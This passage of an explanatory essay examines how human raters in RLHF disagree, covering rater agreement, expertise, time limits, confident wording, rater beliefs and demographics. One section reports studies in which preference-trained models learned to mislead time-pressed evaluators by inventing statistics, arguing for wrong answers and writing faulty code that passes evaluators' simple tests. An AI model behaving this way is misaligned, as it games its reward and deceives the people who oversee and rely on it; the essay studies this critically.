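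The follow-up also weakens some of the evidence for the earlier mismatch. Its better-trained raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary supplied with it. When the researchers checked these cases by hand, they generally agreed with the raters, so the supplied summaries may have been poor. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did badly with the newly trained raters, whereas the earlier raters had preferred the opening sentences to a person's summary 97% of the time. The two projects selected their posts differently, but a gap that wide suggests that the first group of raters had been using a different standard.

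### Later assistants

OpenAI reported how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and so had not been selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, agreed more often, at 77.3%. Agreement within a group is therefore a poor guide to whether its members choose as a developer would.

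The test of InstructGPT's reward models on raters left out of training also compared raters only with other raters, so it doesn't measure how much raters differed from OpenAI's researchers or from users.

Anthropic compared raters' judgments with researchers' for its 2022 assistant. Bai and colleagues reported that the two groups agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. Their dataset excluded comparisons on which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, so the disagreements were not limited to pairs that raters found nearly equal.

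The size of the difference implied by 63% agreement depends on how often people in the same group would have agreed about the same conversations. If two researchers would have agreed 73% of the time, and two raters would have too, the typical gap between the groups is 32 points. If both rates were 65%, the gap is 14 points. OpenAI's rates can't substitute for these missing rates, because open-ended conversations may be harder to judge than summaries of a short text. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample represented the data poorly, since reward models predicted raters' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

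In the same test, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained only on raters' choices. Training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes, so some of the disagreement at Anthropic was probably also noise rather than a difference in what the two groups wanted.

### Better judgment or learned conformity

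A high agreement rate can also result from pressure to agree. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built at Peking University to make language models safer. The contractor AIJet Data supplied about 70 raters, picked from roughly 200 candidates by a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The raters marked each of a model's replies to provocative questions as safe or unsafe, then ranked the replies to the same question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

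AIJet's staff checked each batch, and the researchers then re-judged at least a tenth of it. The researchers accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%, and they rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

Ji and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change in the task. At first, raters decided whether a reply was safe and ranked it in a single step. Later, they answered yes or no for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, before ranking anything. This change alone raised agreement by about 15%. Raters who work through a list may judge better because they notice harms they would miss if they relied on a general impression.

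However, many of the early disputes were about policy. Raters and researchers disagreed about how far a false answer should count as harmful, and about how an assistant should treat subjects like gun control and the legalization of marijuana. The guideline settled the first question by counting a falsehood as unsafe only if it involved personal safety, the law or morality. For example, it instructed raters to mark as safe a reply falsely claiming that Ukraine had held a presidential election on January 6, 2021. A rater who used to mark such replies unsafe and now marks them safe has learned the researchers' definition of unsafe rather than become better at recognizing harm.

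Since the researchers' own answers were the standard, the team could not tell from a rising agreement rate which kind of learning had taken place. To find out, they would have needed a comparison with people outside the project, or items whose answers could be checked independently. Ji and colleagues saw some of this danger and set the threshold at 90% partly because a higher one could have introduced more of their own team's biases.

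The pressure may have had little effect on the rankings. Two people who each match a fixed set of yes-or-no answers 90% of the time must match each other at least 80% of the time. The raters agreed 81.7% of the time when they marked replies as safe or unsafe. But they were still far from a common standard on the rankings, which are what a reward model learns from. They agreed on which of two replies was more helpful 62.4% of the time, and on which was less harmful 60.9% of the time. Unless those lower rates come from unusually difficult items, the 88% to 92% agreement with the researchers probably refers to the safety labels.

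A developer that wants raters to apply its policy trains them to conform to it. But the agreement rate then describes only the trained raters and isn't evidence of how other people would judge the same replies.

### Crowdworkers and screened experts

The public dataset MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two people screened as experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale that allowed ties. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses these judgments to test how much the choice of rater pool matters.

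When the two experts or the two crowdworkers split, there was no majority, and any rule for breaking the split would be arbitrary. Jha, an independent researcher, therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including cases where one pair called a tie and the other named a winner. They named opposite winners on 9.2%.

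Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because people are more likely to be unanimous about easy comparisons. The paper's lowest reversal rate, 2.5%, appears to count the same comparisons, about 265, but is a share of all 10,461 comparisons instead of 2,885. That calculation treats every split as a tie, so only unanimous pairs can contradict each other.

It is less clear that these reversals reflect different standards, because the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. With that much disagreement, two pairs of judges drawn from the same population would often contradict each other by chance. Suppose that on every comparison 65% of all judges, expert or not, prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other and 15% call a tie. Two judges would then disagree 51.5% of the time, close to the rate for MultiPref's experts. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still give different verdicts 23%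 of the time, including the 14% of the time when they would pick opposite winners.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which lowers these figures. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on a quarter of the comparisons and picks one of the three verdicts at random on the rest. Two judges then disagree half the time, while unanimous pairs give different verdicts 17% of the time and opposite winners about 6% of the time. Jha's 9.2% for opposite winners lies between the figures for the two invented cases, and the 23.6% for different verdicts is barely above the higher figure. Chance could therefore account for most of the disagreement between MultiPref's pools.

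Jha found that the pools agreed no more often when one model was much better than the other, which counts against the explanation that people disagreed mainly about close calls. But the gap in quality between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular answers, since a weak model sometimes gives the better reply.

MultiPref keeps each person's verdict, so anyone could run a more direct test by excluding ties and calculating how often two crowdworkers agree, how often two experts agree, and how often a crowdworker agrees with an expert. Most preference datasets do not allow this. Jha tried two others but could not use them, because one had only one rater per conversation and the other did not record who rated what.

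A smaller comparison of judges used MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited each had a clear verdict on 246 comparisons. They gave different verdicts on 30.5% of these and named opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21. The creators were researchers, not hired raters, so this is closer to a test of developers against experts. As with the MultiPref result, some of the reversals would have happened by chance, which weakens the finding.

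### Why an unchanged ranking proves little

Benchmarks often use such comparisons to rank models. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by the experts' verdicts and then by the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. The same happened with the six models in MT-Bench. This might suggest that the choice of pool makes no difference once enough comparisons are added up.

But the order also depends on how far apart the models are. Switching pools changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. One neighboring pair on the MultiPref ranking was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that the two would change places. When Jha repeatedly drew new samples from the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

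A change in the ranking becomes very likely when more models fall within the same range of win rates. Jha put the chance that at least one model moves at 86% for ten models and above 99.9% for twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that changing the pool affects each one independently, and Jha had only six models to check them with. Public rankings often bunch models more closely, which would make changes even more likely.

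The changes in win rate are also better evidence than the individual reversals that the pools really differ. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. If disagreements between the pools had been equally likely to help or hurt each model, its win rate would typically have changed by about one point, by a rough estimate. The actual changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. So the experts and the crowdworkers probably favored somewhat different models, though a few raters with strong preferences who judged many comparisons could produce the same pattern.

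A reward model learns from individual comparisons, not from a ranking. Jha conjectures that training inherits the disagreements that a ranking doesn't show, but did not test this.

### When crowdworkers are more generous than experts

A study of supportive conversations offers clearer evidence of different standards. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues collected judgments of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the other person's feelings or gave unsolicited advice. The questions came from four published or newly devised rating schemes and covered 21 qualities.

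The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings. It is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The typical score between two experts was 0.58. The typical score between the experts' median rating and the crowdworkers' was 0.33 in the paper's results but 0.20 in its discussion. The scores for the separate qualities support the 0.33 figure.

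Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Random errors would have raised some ratings and lowered others. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings also did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement, whereas a vote among three raters had brought OpenAI's raters closer to its researchers. Both results suggest that the crowdworkers shared a more generous standard than the experts did.

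In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating them as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's feelings, a third that it showed understanding, and a fourth that it encouraged the person to say more. Kumar and colleagues found that in 48% of the conversations experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

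Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave the supporters credit for good intentions, while the experts judged what the words conveyed. The crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. Even after an hour of training in one of the rating schemes, crowdworkers did not reach the experts' level of agreement, including on the plain question of whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences.

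The experts' standard may not be the right one for a model meant to comfort people. In one of the four sets of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than experts did on six of the nine qualities, with typical scores of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. If the aim is to make users feel understood, the crowdworkers were better stand-ins for users, despite being less qualified.

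Politeness could also explain that result. Kumar and colleagues point out that both crowdworkers and support seekers may give high ratings to be polite. That would make the two groups agree more often even if they noticed different things. A support seeker may also feel better after a reply that an expert has good reason to dislike, and only later realize that it discouraged them from talking about the problem. The support seekers' ratings are their actual approval. The experts' ratings might be closer to what the support seekers would say after more thought, but the study did not ask the support seekers again.

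### How much experts agree

"Expert" means different things in these studies. MultiPref's experts were crowdworkers who had passed a screening for knowledge of a subject, while those who judged empathy had training in communication. Two MultiPref experts judging the same comparison disagreed half the time. Some of this disagreement comes from allowing ties, since three possible verdicts leave more room for disagreement than two. Still, if a developer replaced its crowdworkers with one such expert per comparison, another expert would often have given a different verdict.

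Experts agree more on some questions than others. In the study of empathy, agreement between two experts was typically 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and 0.77 on whether it gave practical advice, both of which can be seen directly in the text. Agreement was typically only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. The researchers had given their experts little or no training in the rating schemes, so experts who practiced together might agree more. As at Peking University, it would then be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from a shared convention.

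Experts may sometimes disagree because they weigh things differently, rather than because one of them is mistaken. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts with backgrounds in language technology or the IT industry and an average of 6.4 years of experience. The experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size, and the researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores.

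Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Since the model and the task were the same, the spread suggests that the experts scored very differently. The spread doesn't directly measure how often the experts agreed with each other, because two experts could both be far from the model in different directions. The model did better on qualities it could judge from the proposal's text than on those that required outside knowledge or a value judgment.

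The experts also wrote down how they assigned their scores. When Lin and colleagues edited the model using these criteria, it was less accurate for seven of the nine experts than when they edited it using only a description of each expert's background. The researchers concluded that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be later justifications. The editing method may also have been a poor way to convey written rules to a model.

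If experts do struggle to state their criteria, a guideline will have the same limits, since it is also a written account of someone's standards. A pharmacist could tell raters to prefer answers about ibuprofen that mention kidney disease, but might find it harder to specify how prominent a warning can be before it frightens people off a safe dose. Raters can learn some of this from examples and corrections. OpenAI's guideline for summaries listed six qualities in rough order of importance and stated that there were no firm rules for trading one against another. OpenAI told raters that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback".

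## Experiments on time, task format and consistency

A rater's choice can also depend on how much time they have, whether they see one answer or two, and how capable they think the model is. If the same person would choose differently under other conditions, part of what a reward model learns reflects the working conditions rather than the rater's opinion of the answers.

### Three minutes to check an argument

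Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people who have little time. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. People with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem (34 on average).

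For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after.

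The researchers trained the reading model with RLHF twice, using a different reward model each time. They trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

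| Task and source of the reward | True accuracy | Evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | Little or no gain | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | Little or no gain | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | Little or no gain | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

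The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained.

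The trained reading model invented statistics. It also argued for wrong answers more consistently than the earlier model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the students' own tests.

A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators could not read it all in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and check parts of it. But Wen and colleagues gave no group a longer limit, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the errors came from lack of time.

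Researchers also dispute whether ordinary preference training produces such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages very short. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened passage lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. It therefore could not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

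Chandna and colleagues then repeated the ChatbotArena training with a newer model, full passages and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result. They retrained only this setup and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems.

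Their criticism applies to how the model learned to mislead people. It doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved false arguments when they had three minutes and the passage on the screen. Researchers don't yet know how often standard training teaches a model to write such arguments.

The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet the reading model trained with that reward model raised evaluators' error rate by 15.6 points, twice as much as the one trained on ChatbotArena choices. This suggests that careful judgments lose much of their value if the reward model has no access to the material people based them on.

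### Confident wording

In the ibuprofen example, most raters preferred the confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how confidence affects the mistakes people notice. Crowdworkers judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important, while another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. Across 900 texts, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and distortions of what the request said lowered it by much less.

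The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Since this could change the real number of errors, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in authoritative texts than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

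A rater who behaves like these crowdworkers would tend to overlook a mistake in "Yes, an occasional dose is fine" and to suspect one in the answer that recommends a pharmacist. The reward model would then learn to favor confidence partly because raters take it as a sign of accuracy.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't show which causes the other, since people may also judge a text to be confident because it is good. Hosking and colleagues acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, because they had designed the instructions and had an idea of what they would find.

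Raters' general impression of a text still affected their answers when they were asked about errors separately. As a check on attention, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters' answers to a list of specific questions, like the one Ji and colleagues used, may therefore still reflect a first impression.

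### How long a careful choice takes

Direct tests of time limits on preference rating are scarce, but there are figures for how long raters take when they are not rushed. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters spent 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to deliberately difficult prompts. That is about three and a half minutes per answer, slightly more than the three minutes that Google's raters reportedly sometimes had. When raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds, presumably because anyone who compares two long answers properly has already done most of the reading. These timings do not show whether the marking changes which answer raters prefer.

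Experiments on tools and pay have a similar gap. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some crowdworkers a language model's suggestions and compared how long the work took under different conditions. But the crowdworkers were sorting quotations into categories, so the experiment can't show how suggestions would affect a choice between two answers. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the evaluators still made many mistakes. Everyone worked under the same scheme, so the experiment can't show whether a flat fee would have led to more errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which is about monitoring preference raters and giving them incentives, adds that it is unclear how the quality of ratings relates to the performance of the model trained on them.

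### One answer at a time, or two

Developers mostly collect choices between answers because they believe people choose more reliably than they score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. In one task they scored single answers from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw two answers side by side and picked one or declared no preference. Two people judged each pair, and the same people did both tasks at different times. They were asked about "quality", which the instructions did not define.

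Raters agreed with each other only slightly more when they chose directly than when their preferences were inferred from separate scores. Two raters gave the same verdict, including ties, on 59% of pairs with direct choices and 54% with scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for scores.

A rater's direct choice between two answers matched the preference implied by the same rater's scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different raters' direct choices matched each other. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the two tasks, but in 12% of cases the rater scored one answer higher and chose the other.

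The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the two sets of disputed pairs at 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and unrelated sets would score a little over 0.1. So a developer that cleans its data by removing disputed pairs would remove mostly different ones if it asked for scores instead of comparisons. Language models doing the same tasks agreed with one another more than the people did. Their choices matched people's moderately well, but their judgments of how much better the preferred answer was matched poorly.

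The format may not account for all of the 12%. The raters did the two tasks on different occasions, and nobody repeated a task in the same format, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests how large that ordinary inconsistency can be. Participants compared two answers and said which they would rather receive, on a scale that included "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". When the researchers repeated 75 comparisons in a second session, participants preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference between these two figures could be due to chance, but the researchers relied on it when they chose to test models only on the "much better"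 judgments.

If we ignore ties, a rate of 68% corresponds to a person who picks their usual answer four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

The formula for separating noise from a difference between groups also limits how often two individuals can agree. If two people each repeat their own choices 68% of the time, and their choices are independent, they can agree on at most 68% of the same comparisons on average, even if their tastes are identical. Anthropic's 63% agreement between raters and researchers would be less worrying if a similar limit applied. However, nobody measured how often Anthropic's raters repeated their own choices, and the 2026 participants were judging different material.

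### What raters believe about the model

Raters may also consider what they expect the model to do with their feedback. Suppose a rater watches two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car will always steer perfectly, but worse if it sometimes slips. A rater who overestimates the car will reward the cliff road, and training will then teach an unreliable car to drive there.

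In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula like Bradley-Terry in which the scores depend on how well the rater thinks the trained system will act from then on. They also proved a result under the simplifying assumptions that preferences are free of noise and the system obeys all of them. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by at most δ, the system's expected total reward falls by no more than δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to each later step relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgment.

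In simulations on a small grid with a cliff, results were generally best when the simulated raters knew how often the system moved at random. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with raters who assumed it had perfect control than with raters who knew the true figure.

Their experiment with people used clips from a driving simulator. Before rating anything, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random participant who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a random participant who had seen good driving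 about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. Dandekar and colleagues randomly removed eight of those to make the groups equal in size, and analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group.

The experiments did not test written answers, but the same thing could happen there. A rater who believes an assistant often gets drug interactions wrong has a reason to reward it for sending people to a pharmacist, even when the confident answer is right. Another rater who trusts the assistant would reward the confident answer. Their choices would differ although they want the same thing for the patient.

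### Ratings that may express no preference

All these experiments treat a rating as a sign of some preference, even an unstable one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings reflect no preference at all. It starts from survey research of the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

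Ghafouri and colleagues rank ratings by how much information they carry about a person's values. A non-attitude carries none, because the person has no view and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference carries some. The person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out, and might weigh things differently on another day. A genuine preference carries the most and stays fairly stable across time and wording. The researchers treat measurement artifacts, such as answers from someone who misread the task, separately, as faults of the instrument.

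They propose four tests to locate a rating on this spectrum. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or check whether a rater takes a consistent position across items about the same value. Low agreement on a repeated item suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. The tests miss stable differences in how raters interpret a word, which are an important problem. If one rater always reads "helpful" as informative and another always reads it as comforting, both will look consistent.

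They applied some of these tests to two public datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person had rated two nearly identical items in 683 cases, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores differed by that much in 36% of cases, though the requests being compared were less alike. One PRISM rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request that the researchers considered equivalent.

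Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs of conflicting scores for identical text in PRISM, and classified 57% of the pairs as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages are shares of the conflicting pairs, not of all ratings. The classification also relied on the content of the text. A conflict over a greeting, for example, counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives raters little to have a preference about. The finding that all conflicts over generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

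The test of wording used only seven pairs of requests, three of which the researchers considered equivalent. Scores within those three pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. But people may disagree that the requests were equivalent. One of the two reactor requests asked for maximum power output, which a rater could have read as an engineering goal.

### Noise or a different standard

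Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In their detailed results, though, 13.19 points is the gap between raters with below-median and above-median inconsistency. If filtering means dropping the less consistent half, the mean would rise by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

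They conclude that inconsistency is not random noise around a shared opinion, because such noise would not push the average in one direction. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the filtered average is closer to what people think. A rater who gives 95 or more to almost every request will look very consistent, since those scores can't differ by 15 points. A rater who uses the whole scale to try to distinguish one dangerous request from another will have more conflicts and a lower average. Filtering would keep the first rater and remove the second, so some of the link between consistency and severity may come from this effect of the scale.

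Some evidence suggests that filtering raters for consistency does not remove a recognizable group. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency between raters. But the raters removed had rated requests as less harmful on average, whatever their background, so filtering changes the standard for judging harm even if it leaves the pool's demographic make-up unchanged.

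To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare consistent and inconsistent raters with similar average scores, and repeat identical requests to see whether lenient raters stay lenient. They could also check whether each rater ranks the requests in the same order each time. A person may score two requests at 70 and 50 one day and at 50 and 30 the next, but regard the first as worse both times. A shift that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't affect a choice between two answers, so filtering raters by their scores could discard people whose choices are usable.

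Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences can be worth training on. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the variation shows how weak the preference is. A filter that kept only choices that were the same every time would discard that information. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### The strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another reason why one person's choices may change. Under prolonged stress, for example after hours of reading about abuse or suicide, raters may come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings over answers that move on to advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis, but they claim no direct evidence that stress has changed preference raters' choices. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content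 moderation.

A small shift shared across raters could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to pick the validating answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in that answer's favor. Under the formula for reward scores, this split corresponds to a gap of about 0.12, and with beta at 0.1 the tuned model would favor the validating answer by about 3.3 to 1. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

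The most direct test would follow individual raters to see whether their preference for answers that validate the user grows with their exposure to distressing material. That requires records that only developers and their contractors have. The planned pilot compares the outputs of public models instead, so it could show that models differ in how they comfort people but not that strain on raters caused the difference.

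### What more time or help could change

The mistakes most likely to become less common are those a rater could find by checking, such as an invented statistic in an argument about a passage, provided the rater has the passage and time to read it. Raters who check facts should also rely less on a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. They may still like confident writing for its own sake, so their preference for answer A would probably weaken but not disappear. When checking takes expertise, as with many drug interactions, a pharmacist's note would help more than ten extra minutes.

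To correct raters' wrong beliefs about the model, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about its known limitations or showing them its current behavior during the project. This works only if raters can make sense of what they learn. If strain does affect raters' choices, the obvious remedy to try would be shorter sessions and less exposure to disturbing material. Longer sessions with the same material might make the strain worse.

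Extra time would do little for a rater who has no view about which of two greetings is better. Letting the rater declare a tie or skip the item would give a more accurate record. Task format would probably still affect ratings even with extra time, because a person thinking carefully about an answer can notice different things when it appears alone than when it appears beside another answer.

The effect of more time is hardest to predict for constructed preferences. A person judging whether a chatbot's neutral reply about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive may settle on one view after an hour's thought, or may find good reasons for both and become less certain. More time would also not resolve disagreements between people who have thought the question through and value different things.

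## Who the raters are, and how far background changes judgments

Some disagreements that remain after raters have thought carefully may come from differences in their age, country, religion or politics. If so, a developer could change its model's responses by hiring raters in a different place, without changing the guideline. Developers publish little about who their raters are, so most of the evidence on how background affects judgments comes from datasets that researchers built to study it.

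### Nineteen replies

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters about their job and backgrounds in an anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues published the results as percentages, which are converted to counts here. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

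One more reply would have moved most of these figures by about five points, and the other half of the team may have had a different makeup. The survey also counts each person once, regardless of how many judgments they made. If a few raters supplied most of the rankings, as happened at Anthropic and on WebGPT, the typical judgment may have come from someone quite unlike the typical respondent.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed rater demographics. One exception is *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, whose raters were 56% women and 89% aged 18 to 40. Developers have a place to record such facts, since *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a field for them.

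### Fifteen hundred people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records far more about its raters. They were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through the research platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full pool still leaned white, Western and educated.

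Participants first described their background and values. They then held about six conversations on topics they chose: two on anything, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave no guideline on what made an answer good, so the scores reflect ordinary people's approval more closely than trained raters' choices do.

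Background had some effect on what people asked about. Of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

The ranking of the models also changed with the group. Compared with the overall order, Google's palm-2 fell four places among Americans, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Those are large moves in a list of 21, but they are the largest the researchers found across many groups. Drawing random samples of 100 participants also changed the order of the top ten models, so some of the regional moves are probably noise. Others may reflect the different subjects people raised, because some models did well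 on controversial topics and badly on everyday ones.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew people at random, took the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. In the American sample, a model picked by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one picked by 100 people from the representative sample. A model picked by 100 white people seemed to suit the population better on average than the one picked by the representative group, but it suited non-white people less well.

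Even a rater pool that mirrored the population exactly would leave most people with a model they would not have chosen. In the American sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time it appeared. Picking at random among the four answers on the screen would give 25%.

### A small difference that can reverse a model

Most of the variation in people's choices can lie within groups even when the groups differ. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, prefer the confident answer about ibuprofen. If you know a person's group, you can guess their choice correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in choices (0.1² divided by 0.5²), and the other 96% lies within the groups.

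Yet models trained on the two groups would favor opposite answers, each by about 58 to 1 with beta at 0.1. If background changes which answer most raters prefer, it can determine which answer the model favors, even when it barely helps predict a single rater's choice.

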